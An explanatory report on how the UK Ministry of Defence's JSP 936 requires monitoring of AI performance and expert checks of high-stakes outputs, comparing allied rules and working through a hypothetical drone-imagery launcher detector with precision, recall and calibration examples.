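# Monitoring AI performance in defence and having experts check high-stakes outputs

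## What monitoring and expert checks are for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a department-wide directive, deals with AI errors in service in two sentences (paragraph 180). The first requires defence organisations to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate" to ensure that it remains acceptable against the system's operational requirements during use. Under the second, a "relevant subject matter expert" should apply additional checks to the output of AI that supports "important/risky decision-making".

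Monitoring here means comparing a system's outputs with what was really the case, often enough to notice if the results get worse. In an expert check, a person who knows the field reviews a single output before anyone relies on it for a decision. For example, an imagery analyst might check a label on a satellite photograph. The directive covers software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, decision aids for planning and logistics, language models in personnel work, and the learning algorithms in autonomous systems. It excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk, and a footnote makes users responsible for checking that output.

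### What the two sentences require

"Operational requirements" are what the system has to achieve for its users in real conditions. For software that looks for rocket launchers in drone footage, the requirement might be that analysts miss very few launchers and do not spend hours checking tractors that the software mistook for launchers. An "acceptable level" then needs a number, such as the largest share of launchers that can be missed. Paragraph 180 does not give one, though elsewhere the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define performance targets for the operating context. The words "during use" mean that teams cannot rely on scores from the original tests.

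The directive also gives no interval, share of outputs or formula for the "appropriate rate". Paragraph 179, which requires organisations to monitor the environment around the system, is just as vague, requiring only a "contextually appropriate rate". A single figure would hardly suit both a personnel chatbot and an armed vehicle, but without one, two teams could check the same system, one daily and the other yearly, and both claim to comply. Part 2 of the directive, which contains guidance, may give more detail, but the public has no access to it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's science laboratory.

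The second sentence leaves even more to judgement. The ministry does not define an "important/risky" decision. Its five-step scale of ethical risk, from minor to critical, determines who must approve an AI project, but paragraph 180 does not link the term to it. The directive also does not define a "relevant subject matter expert", and when it was published the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. The term most naturally means an expert in the subject of the output rather than in machine learning. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) takes a similar view in its AI handbook, where military personnel often serve as the domain specialists. The sentence also does not specify when the check should happen, although a check made after a decision cannot protect that decision.

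The UK Ministry of Defence's directive uses "must" for monitoring AI performance and "should" for expert checks of high-stakes outputs. In the preface, the Ministry explains that "must" marks a compulsory requirement, whereas "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as possible in the context. An organisation that fields an AI system and never measures its performance is therefore in breach, unless it has shown that compliance is impossible and assessed the added risk. An organisation that bases a risky decision on an unchecked output may have departed only from good practice, although its separate duties on human control and responsibility still apply. In the cover note, the Ministry makes an allowance even for the compulsory requirements. It describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and asks organisations that cannot yet meet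 it to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

Monitoring and expert checking may be looser in practice than the terms suggest. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a Freedom of Information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. On that account, whoever used the tool checks its output, whether or not they are an expert.

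The ministry promised to review the directive, JSP 936, at least every two years. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that an internal version was already in circulation that spring, so a review fell due in 2026, counting from either that version or the public one of November 2024. No revised text has come to light, and version 1.1 is the latest that the public can read. In January 2026 a minister still cited JSP 936 as binding in a written answer to Parliament, *Military Intelligence* (Pollard, 2026). In June the department's leaders promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on the legal and ethical framework in a public letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), but did not mention JSP 936.

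### Why approval before fielding is not enough

A test shows how a system performs under the conditions of the test. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it has performed acceptably and for which it is approved. For the launcher detector, the ODD might be daylight footage from one type of drone over temperate farmland in summer. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that AI can't be expected to be reliable outside its ODD or guaranteed to be free from error inside it. Paragraphs 179 and 180 therefore set separate duties to monitor the environment and the system's performance. Monitoring the environment shows whether the system has left its approved conditions, while monitoring performance shows whether it still works, inside or outside those conditions.

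American work on assurance (building justified confidence in a system) reaches the same conclusion. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, divides the process into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it, and the last phase continues while the system is in use. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, though six months should not be read as a typical lifetime.

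What could go wrong in those six months? The launcher detector can serve as an invented example for each of the main causes.

The simplest cause of a drop in performance is a change of place, season or equipment. For example, a model that learned to detect vehicles by their contrast with a field can lose that contrast when the unit moves north and snow falls. A replacement camera with a different resolution could cause a similar drop even in perfect weather. The problem is worse for civilian technology, which developers may have designed for milder conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams that buy a civilian robotic or autonomous system to identify the "military delta" in its operational design domain (ODD) and to test for any drop in performance.

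Then the enemy changes its equipment, which it could do without knowing that the detector exists. Launcher crews fit cages and netting over their vehicles, perhaps only to protect themselves from drones, and the vehicles' outline from above no longer matches the training images. The enemy also starts using a new type of launcher that is not in the training images.

To deceive the software, an enemy must at least suspect that it is analysing the footage. The enemy can then put out inflatable launchers to generate false reports, or paint a real one with a pattern that leads the model to label it a lorry. The directive requires security analysis to cover such misleading inputs, as well as the poisoning of training data. Deception makes monitoring harder because the enemy chooses where the model makes errors. If the crews disguise only their six most valuable launchers, the overall error rate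 may hardly change.

Operators can also change what they use the system for. Suppose the detector was approved to sort footage so that analysts first saw the images most likely to show a launcher. Months later, a busy headquarters begins to treat the absence of a detection as evidence that a road is clear. The detector's error rate hasn't changed, but a missed launcher can now expose a convoy to fire instead of just delaying an analyst's review, so an error rate that met the old requirement may fail the new one. When the context of use changes, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a new review of how people control the system and who is accountable for it.

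Updates are the last cause, and the easiest to mistake for an improvement. When the supplier retrains the detector to recognise the new launcher, it can get worse at recognising the old one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The directive therefore calls for testing both existing and new behaviour after an update. It also requires proof that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, even if the model is the same.

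Several of these causes are forms of drift, which are changes over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can degrade performance. Snow changes the inputs. A change in how inputs relate to correct answers is harder to see. A white pickup truck may belong to a farmer in spring and carry a mortar team by autumn, so the correct label changes even though the photograph looks the same. A software update or a new use by operators is not drift in this sense, because it changes the model or the requirement rather than the world. The directive mentions "model drift" as an unwanted result of updates but does not define it.

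Checking whether the detector's labels are right requires ground truth, the best available evidence of what was actually there. For example, a patrol might reach the treeline and find either a launcher or a tractor. In war, such evidence often comes late or never. This is a practical argument for the separate duty to monitor the environment, because anyone can see that it has snowed without knowing which labels are wrong.

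### Average performance and the single output

Monitoring estimates how often a system is wrong across many outputs. Experts check whether a particular output is wrong, which a low overall error rate does little to establish.

Suppose the detector is wrong in 2% of its outputs and the acceptable limit is 3%. About 20 of every 1,000 outputs will be wrong. Flawless monitoring will correctly show that the system is within its limit, but it won't identify which outputs are wrong. If commanders act on 50 of the outputs and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those 50 is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

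The average error rate can also differ greatly from the rate for a particular kind of case. If 5% of the images show snow and the detector is wrong on a quarter of them, it can still average 2% by being wrong on only 0.8% of the rest. An officer looking at a snowy image then faces a one-in-four chance of error, even though the monitored average is one in fifty.

The UK Ministry of Defence bases much of its case for using AI on average performance. It accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual output, but argues that they can still judge a system's overall risk and performance. It adds that some systems can tolerate incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. This is reasonable for a tool that plans supply routes. One poor route in a hundred wastes some fuel, and an expert who reviewed every route would use up the time the tool was meant to save. The argument weakens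 as the harm from a single error grows, and the second sentence of paragraph 180 is meant for decisions where that harm would be serious. It matters especially for language models, whose wrong answers, the directive warns, can be credible enough to mislead an operator.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a recent US strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. If that account is right, a low error rate across all the other targets would not have protected the people in the school. The fault would also have been in the input data, so a reviewer who checked only whether the output followed from the input would have approved it. One known reason human oversight fails is automation bias, the tendency to accept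 a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence.

British ministers have described a less lethal case. Army engineers have tested drones that use AI to look for explosive hazards, and Pollard (2026) explains in *Unmanned Air Systems* that trained personnel keep control over decisions to identify and neutralise them. This control matters because a detector with an excellent record can still mistake a mine for a stone and put a soldier in danger. The project has no formal programme to buy the equipment at scale, so it shows what the ministry intends but not yet how well such checks work in routine service.

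Expert checks cannot replace monitoring. An analyst who confirms one label learns almost nothing about the error rate. Several hundred checks provide more information, but experts reviewed those outputs because the decisions were important, and they may be harder or easier than the rest. The checks also provide no information about the launchers that the detector never flagged, because there was no output to review.

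## What defence rules require and how far they are followed

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, makes a chain of people responsible for the monitoring and the expert check, from the project team up to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Paragraph 180 of the directive does not specify who is responsible. The ministry's aviation regulator and AI centre have since added their own guidance, and allied governments have approached both duties differently.

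### Who is accountable in the UK

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army or the procurement agency Defence Equipment and Support, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). This officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance. Each year the organisation's executive board must send the second permanent under-secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance backed by auditable evidence.

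A yearly statement is too slow to catch a failing system. If the launcher detector began to miss half the launchers a week after the Army's board signed, the next statement would be 51 weeks away. Monitoring has to find the fault, and the senior officers do not do the monitoring. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's public summary of the organisations' statements, says that RAISOs make sure the right structures, escalation routes and assurance processes exist, but are not responsible for technical delivery, system-level assurance or operational deployment. Most risks stay at local level, and the senior responsible owner, the official in charge of a project, passes the larger ones upwards. For the launcher detector, the RAISO would answer for whether the Army had a process for measuring missed launchers, and the project's staff would answer for the measurement.

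A project rated critical or severe on the ministry's scale of ethical risk needs approval from the second permanent under-secretary or, in exceptional cases, ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation. Teams base the rating on the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended".

An expert check can therefore lower a system's risk rating before anyone has measured how many errors the check catches. Suppose the launcher detector would pose a major risk on its own, but the team rates it as moderate because an analyst will confirm every label. The approval then stays within the Army. If the analysts later have time to confirm only half the labels, the system is running at a risk that nobody at the right level has accepted. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's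 life, so the team should raise the rating again, but first someone has to notice that labels are going unchecked.

Responsibility can also get lost when a system moves from one organisation to another. The previous owner's RAISO must make sure that the new owner has proper accountability mechanisms, and the new owner's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. If the AI comes from abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence expected transfers from research and procurement teams to operational commands to become more common. A command that inherits a model may also be unable to investigate a rising error rate because the supplier controls the data. The directive therefore recommends considering through-life support in contracts, including access to data, algorithms and models.

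For large projects, or those with a significant ethical risk, the ministry recommends an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance. The manager can be someone who already works on safety or quality, provided they are competent and independent enough.

The Ministry of Defence lists setting out how a team will monitor performance through the system's life and report the results as a typical objective of planning. The project plan would be the obvious place to record a monitoring rate, but the ministry does not explicitly ask teams to include one.

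The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's source of technical guidance on AI, published more practical guidance in its 2026 *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook maps recommended activities, the evidence they require and the escalation routes between development teams, senior responsible officers and RAISOs. It also includes resources for monitoring after deployment and presents assurance as a cycle that teams have to repeat.

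The handbook's templates may matter more for monitoring than the process map does. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the wider system and the environment in which it operates. Without such records, a unit that measures a 4% error rate can't tell whether the model has got worse or was always that bad. Whittaker mentions no monitoring rate and no requirement for an expert to review outputs. The handbook's legal and ethical material was still in development when he wrote.

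### The aviation regulator's approach

The Military Aviation Authority regulates the safety of military aircraft. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN 2025/04, 2025) covers AI in safety-related systems that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice is guidance and is not specifically aimed at logistics or administrative software. It repeats the ministry's demand for clear performance targets and for a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

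The main difference from JSP 936 is the role of an outside regulator. A team that wants to put AI in a certified aircraft should raise a formal review item and get the regulator's agreement to its assurance approach. A similar procedure applies to military air traffic equipment. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need certification, the level of scrutiny depends on factors such as the risk to other people's lives, and the regulator recommends that teams talk to it early.

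The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges that nobody can test an AI in every foreseeable operating condition. Some teams will be unable to demonstrate compliance, because no suitable standard exists or because the AI is too unpredictable. The regulator still expects these teams to gather evidence through trials, testing and analysis. It also expects them to have mechanisms for "continuing performance monitoring for counter-evidence of system Safety", but does not specify how often this monitoring should take place.

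Checking that average performance is still acceptable can miss evidence against a safety case. Suppose the safety case for an AI engine controller assumes that the controller never cuts thrust sharply below 500 feet. A single recorded case would undermine that assumption, even if the controller's other 10,000 commands that week were correct. A team that tracked only the share of correct commands would see 99.99% and might do nothing.

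The regulator relies on design more than on human review, which makes sense for systems that act too quickly for anyone to check each output. It recommends that early projects train a model and then keep it fixed during use. Engineers can add safety monitors, built with traditional software techniques, that keep the aircraft's behaviour within bounds. A system that adapts in flight may need measures such as manual overrides or kill switches, because engineers do not yet know how to assure adaptive systems well. A fixed model also makes monitoring easier to interpret, because if its results get worse, the cause is probably a change in the inputs, the equipment or the way people use the model.

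### American, allied and European rules

The main American texts date from 2023 and 2024, before the change of administration in January 2025, and may no longer apply in late 2026. The status of the 2024 national security framework is the most doubtful, because President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in his first week back in office.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit takes project teams through a six-part assessment that ends with "Detect via Continuous Monitoring". This makes monitoring a normal part of a project, but the toolkit is not a binding order.

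Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is binding but applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but a person does not have to approve every target. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Later tests are triggered by changes to the system rather than by a fixed schedule. This works well for software updates, but an enemy's use of decoys would not trigger a test because the weapon itself would not have changed.

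DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In an operational test, typical users try the equipment under realistic conditions. Such a test can provide a baseline for later monitoring but, like any approval before fielding, cannot replace that monitoring.

The White House framework of October 2024 came closest to paragraph 180. It required national security agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI regularly, provide human oversight and keep an annual inventory of its uses. It was also more specific than the British directive about some high-stakes outputs. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel responsible for those estimates. They also could not issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficient warning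 to readers. The casualty rule specifies both the output and who must oversee it, which paragraph 180 leaves open.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. They committed to testing and assuring systems within well-defined uses throughout their life, and to being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. Each state decides how to do this. According to the Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was working on a certification standard in 2024, which could in time make national practices easier to compare. The JAPCC handbook of March 2026 advises commanders to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them, but its advice is not binding.

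The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring and human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on military capabilities, published a white paper on military AI, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. The paper is advisory because the agency does not regulate national armed forces.

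The New Zealand Ministry of Defence has a much narrower rule that makes human checks compulsory. Staff must not treat the output of generative AI as factually accurate without "reasonable levels of validation and fact-checking". They also need a Deputy Secretary's approval before they use AI-generated information in the ministry's work. This involves a second person, but a senior official may know less about the subject than the staff member seeking approval.

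| Rule or guidance | What staff monitor | How often | Who is accountable | Whether a person must review outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Performance against operational requirements | "An appropriate rate" | RAISO for the organisation's processes; project staff and risk owners for the system | Good practice for important or risky decisions |
| Military Aviation Authority, RN 2025/04 | Counter-evidence of safety | Continuing, with no set interval | Applicant, with the regulator's agreement to the approach | No general rule; relies mainly on design |
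| *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, according to Whittaker | Risks and benefits, including after deployment | Repeated cycle | Development teams, senior responsible officers and RAISOs | No rule mentioned |
| US Responsible AI Toolkit | AI systems in use | Continuously | Project team | No binding rule |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Before fielding and after changes | Commanders, operators and senior reviewers | Human judgement over force, but not approval of every target |
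| US national security framework (2024) | High-impact AI | Regularly, plus an annual inventory | Agencies | Human oversight, with trained staff for casualty estimates |
| NATO principles | Reliability and unintended consequences | Throughout the system's life | Each member state | No set review |
| New Zealand Ministry of Defence | Generative AI output | Whenever staff rely on it | Staff and the Deputy Secretary | Yes, with senior approval |

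### Judgement or a fixed minimum

The British Ministry of Defence does not explain why paragraph 180 contains no number, but it gives a general reason for avoiding detailed rules on AI assurance. Technologies and development methods vary so much that the ministry considers it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how teams should deal with the differences between AI and traditional software. Risk owners have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The Army, in a comment the ministry published in 2025, accepted the need for careful planning but warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

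Requiring staff to check a fixed share of outputs could lead to too many checks on some tools and too few on others. If the share were 1%, a translation tool that produces 50,000 outputs a day would get 500 checks daily, which may be more than anyone needs. A planning aid that produces 20 plans a month would get one check every five months, even though a bad plan could lead to deaths. Checking at fixed intervals has similar problems. A monthly check wastes effort on a tool that nobody used that month, and comes too late for a detector that a unit takes to a new country the next day.

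A minimum requirement can also become a target. A team with good reason to check every day may check only once a month because inspectors ask for no more. If ground truth is unavailable, staff with a quota to meet may score outputs against guesses. The figures would look complete, but commanders would learn little from them about performance.

Even so, there are serious reasons to set a minimum rate. Monitoring takes up analysts' time and produces nothing visible while the system works well, so a busy headquarters has reason to cut it first. The team that chooses the rate also does the monitoring, so it has an incentive to choose a low one. An auditor can report a breach if a team misses a fixed minimum, but can only dispute the team's judgement if the rule requires "an appropriate rate".

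A single monitoring rate for all of defence would still be hard to justify. A better minimum would be to require every team to write down its own rate, the reasons for it and the events that call for an extra check, and to get agreement from someone outside the team. Aviation teams already seek outside agreement to their assurance approach, and other teams could put the rate in their project plans. An auditor could then tell when a team had broken its own rule. However, the outsider would need enough expertise to refuse a bad plan, and the ministry is short of such people.

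### What the public record shows about practice

The Ministry of Defence's 2025 report describes no clear breach of the monitoring duty, but it lacks the figures a reader would need to rule one out. It does not give the number of AI systems in service, the share that teams monitor, the rates they chose, the errors they found or the number of expert checks.

The report covers 17 organisations with a RAISO and describes the implementation of responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. Several were building the directive's requirements into their existing assurance processes. This is evidence that the organisations have begun to set up oversight processes, but it does not show that those processes detect failing systems. The organisations also assessed themselves, and the ministry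 published a summary instead of their statements and the evidence behind them. The report ends with a promise to implement its recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

Its most worrying finding is that all the statements identified a need for more suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. Much of the discussion is about AI specialists, so it is better evidence of the capacity to monitor systems than of the capacity for expert checks. An intelligence unit could have plenty of imagery analysts who can check a label, but nobody who can work out why the error rate has risen. The organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry admitted that it had not finished turning its policy into guidance for specific uses. These problems make full compliance across the department in 2025 unlikely, but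 they do not prove a breach, because the directive's cover note anticipated that some organisations could not comply at first.

One promising practice was to appoint working-level responsible AI officers, with a clear route for raising problems with the RAISO. The Ministry of Defence compares them to staff in military safety programmes, who pass on guidance and report incidents. An analyst who keeps seeing the same mistake would then know whom to tell. The report does not record how many of these officers there are or how many incidents they have reported.

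The freedom-of-information answer that Thomas reported in November 2026 concerns a different use of AI, in policy documents. JSP 936 does not require a central record of such documents, so the lack of central tracking is not a breach. The directive does require any document or image produced with the help of AI to be labelled as such. The ministry did this in the foreword to the directive and at the end of its 2025 report, which discloses the use of AI for spelling checks and summaries. A policy paper produced with the help of AI but not labelled could therefore be a breach.

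Leaving staff to verify the AI's information themselves may be enough for a low-risk document. It may not be enough for a policy paper that informs a decision about deploying troops. The paper's author may be an expert, but may also be a generalist who used AI because the subject was unfamiliar. A generalist's own check would fall short of what paragraph 180 recommends, but it would not break a compulsory rule.

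Pressure to move quickly could weaken both duties. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes efforts to integrate AI "at pace" under a group called Taskforce RAID. The defence company Arondite, which already works with the Royal Navy's Commando Force and the Army's 16 Air Assault Brigade, will contribute. The risk depends on which procedures the taskforce's staff may skip. A faster way to sign contracts would not affect the duty to monitor. An exemption from monitoring would be far more serious, and JSP 936 would require the team to assess and manage the additional risk. An exemption from "standard procedural controls" is therefore evidence of non-compliance only if it covers monitoring and the team has skipped that assessment.

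In the United States, the clearest public change is a cut to the staff who oversee testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The office provides independent oversight of tests that the armed services carry out. With fewer staff, it can question fewer results, so weak evidence is more likely to pass unnoticed. The cut does not breach the testing rules, and it affects monitoring after fielding only indirectly, through the quality of the baseline that testing provides. Later decisions may have changed the office's staffing by late 2026.

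Defence ministries have a good reason to keep some performance data secret. If the British Army published the conditions in which its launcher detector fails, an enemy would know how to hide launchers. But the ministry could publish the share of its systems that have a monitoring plan, and the share of planned checks that teams missed, without revealing any system's weaknesses. Parliament could then see whether organisations follow the rule, though not how well each system performs.

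## Turning an operational requirement into a measurable limit

Under the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, each team sets its own figure for acceptable performance. Paragraph 76 requires teams to demonstrate that they meet their performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces or assists an existing method, they must also consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, paragraph 77 suggests showing that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent".

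Paragraphs 140 and 148 recommend that teams should state performance requirements alongside functional ones and explain how they will demonstrate each of them, with "meaningful measures of acceptable performance" for both testing and operations. Some convenient measures don't work in operations. On a test range, staff know where every vehicle is because they placed it there. Nobody has that information in the field, so a team that sets a limit only on missed vehicles may never be able to check it.

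### From a mission need to a limit

Suppose the launcher detector now flags any military vehicle in drone images and produces 2,000 flags a day. This workload is invented but realistic in scale. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) puts the capacity of the Maven Smart System, the main American AI targeting platform, at around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

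The headquarters needs to find enemy vehicles without wasting too much of its analysts' time on tractors. That waste can be measured by the share of the detector's flags that are wrong. An analyst takes about six minutes to rule out a wrong flag, and the headquarters can spare 20 analyst hours a day for this. That is enough time for 200 wrong flags, or 10% of the detector's daily flags. At 20%, the analysts would lose 40 hours a day, which is all the time the detector was supposed to save.

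The acceptable limit is therefore 10%, and a rate of 20% is unacceptable. The team needs both numbers because no practical check can reliably distinguish 10% from 10.1%. A detector with a rate of 12% already fails the requirement, although a check may take a while to detect the failure. The check must be almost certain to detect a rate of 20%.

The team also has to define a wrong flag. A flagged tractor is clearly an error. A headquarters counting the enemy's remaining strength would also call a flagged burnt-out tank an error, but one mapping old battle sites might not. The team must also decide how to count repeated sightings, because if one tractor appears in 40 consecutive frames, counting by frame turns one mistake into 40. In this example, a flag is wrong if it does not mark a usable military vehicle, and repeated sightings of the same object in one flight count once.

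A different use would need a different limit. If the flags went straight onto a list of targets, civilian lives would matter far more than analyst hours. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument for accepting more errors at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, commanders might use software that can detect a ship but not identify it. They would be less willing to take that risk in a city.

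The team then sets a confidence level, because a detector whose true rate of wrong flags is 12% could easily show a rate of 9% in a small sample. At 95% confidence, for example, a detector that exceeds the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. The necessary sample size depends on the confidence level chosen.

Finally, the team states the conditions under which the limit applies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* limits assurance to a system "operating within its defined scope". The complete limit for the detector might require 95% confidence that no more than 10% of flags are wrong when it is used in daylight, over snow-free farmland and with the approved camera.

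### Precision, recall and calibration

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector flags. Overall accuracy is the share of all its outputs that are right, including every empty field it correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose a day's footage divides into one million small image sections, without repeats. Of these, 2,250 contain one military vehicle each and the rest contain none.

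| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed vehicles | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 1,800 | 200 | 450 | 90% | 80% | 99.94% |
| At the unacceptable level | 1,600 | 400 | 650 | 80% | 71% | 99.90% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,250 | Undefined | 0% | 99.78% |

Software that never flags anything is 99.78% accurate because almost every section is empty. A drop from acceptable to unacceptable performance lowers accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a monthly report. A team looking for rare targets should therefore not set its limit on overall accuracy.

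Precision isn't enough either. Most detectors score each possible vehicle and flag those above a cut-off. If the supplier raises the cut-off until only the 100 most obvious vehicles are flagged, precision may approach 100% while more than 2,000 vehicles go unreported. The team should also set a minimum recall, perhaps 80%, and measure it at the same cut-off as precision.

A tool with poor precision can also make a valuable detection. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, Kraus (2026) describes an early American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. At the time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Whether such a tool is worth using depends on how much time people have to reject its mistakes.

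Precision also changes with the number of vehicles in the area. If the enemy withdraws and leaves only 225 vehicles, the same detector will find about 180 of them and still produce about 200 wrong flags. Its precision drops from 90% to 47%, although neither the software nor the landscape has changed. The analysts still lose the same 20 hours, so a team concerned mainly with analysts' time might also limit the number of wrong flags per day.

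For the same reason, a test with too many vehicles can make a detector look much better than it is. If half the test images contained vehicles, this detector's precision would be almost 100%. The Ministry of Defence recommends considering extra examples of rare classes to help a model learn to recognise them, but it also requires teams to specify the data distributions for training and testing. A team can measure recall on a vehicle-rich test, but it has to adjust the precision figure for the number of vehicles it expects in the field.

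A system is well calibrated if the outputs to which it assigns a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the detector assigns a confidence of 98% to 1,000 of its daily flags and 82% to the other 1,000. If 980 of the first group and 820 of the second are right, it is well calibrated. If 900 are right in each group, overall precision is still 90%, but an analyst gains nothing by checking the less confident flags first.

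Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. If 90% of a detector's flags were correct and it gave every flag 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but an analyst couldn't tell which flags to doubt. The figures should also vary between easy and difficult cases.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined system that helps protect a military camp and shows an officer its confidence in each prediction. In one scene, it reports high confidence that it has detected moving people but low confidence about what they are doing, and they turn out to be children playing. A single score for the whole alert could have hidden the low confidence. The Ministry of Defence recommends measures of uncertainty that users can understand, but a team also needs to check whether those measures are correct.

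### Different conditions need separate limits

A single limit can hide poor results in snow, and it can also make performance appear to collapse when only the mix of images has changed. In the following example, the unit moves north while the error rate in each condition stays the same.

| Condition | Share of flags wrong | Flags before the move | Wrong flags before | Flags after the move | Wrong flags after |
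|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland | 5% | 1,600 | 80 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Woodland | 20% | 300 | 60 | 600 | 120 |
| Snow | 60% | 100 | 60 | 400 | 240 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 2,000 | 410 (20.5%) |

Before the move, the detector narrowly met the overall limit, even though most of its flags in snow were wrong. Separate limits for snow and farmland would have kept it from being used over snow from the start. With them, the headquarters would also have known that the detector was still safe to use over farmland after the move.

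Target type matters for the same reason. If 20 of the 2,250 vehicles are air-defence launchers and the detector misses all of them, overall recall falls by less than one percentage point, even though a pilot flying over the area would care much more about those 20 than about the lorries.

But a team can't set a limit for every combination. Four terrains, four kinds of weather and ten vehicle types make 160 combinations, with an average of only 12 or 13 flags a day in each. It makes more sense to set separate limits for conditions where engineers expect different error rates or where a mistake would do more harm. If the team has too little evidence for a condition, it can leave that condition out of the approved ODD.

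Published accounts of Project Maven, a US effort begun in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, show that accuracy depends heavily on conditions and that a percentage means little without a definition of what it measures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and buildings a week into the first combat trials. This seems to contradict the account in Kraus that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

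Both Maven figures could be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a vehicle, and the software finds 80 of them but also flags 180 empty images. It classifies 800 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, but 180 of its 260 flags (69%) are wrong. The figures may also come from different places or stages of the trials.

In test results that became public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with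 Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

These older numbers do not measure Maven's performance in late 2026. Bateman and Manson describe how American teams gathered new images and retrained the algorithms overnight during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, after which the software began to find Russian tanks, but they give no new success rate. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that details of an operational system like this are not appropriate to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Maven is still weak in snow or jungle.

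### Comparing the AI with the old method

Equivalence is appealing because it seems unreasonable to demand perfection from software when a headquarters already accepts its analysts' mistakes. The Ministry of Defence applies this reasoning to route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route. *Measuring Reliability*, a card in the AI ethics tool that the ministry's science laboratory helped to develop, is stricter than paragraph 77. It requires any AI that replaces people or established methods to be at least as reliable as what it replaces.

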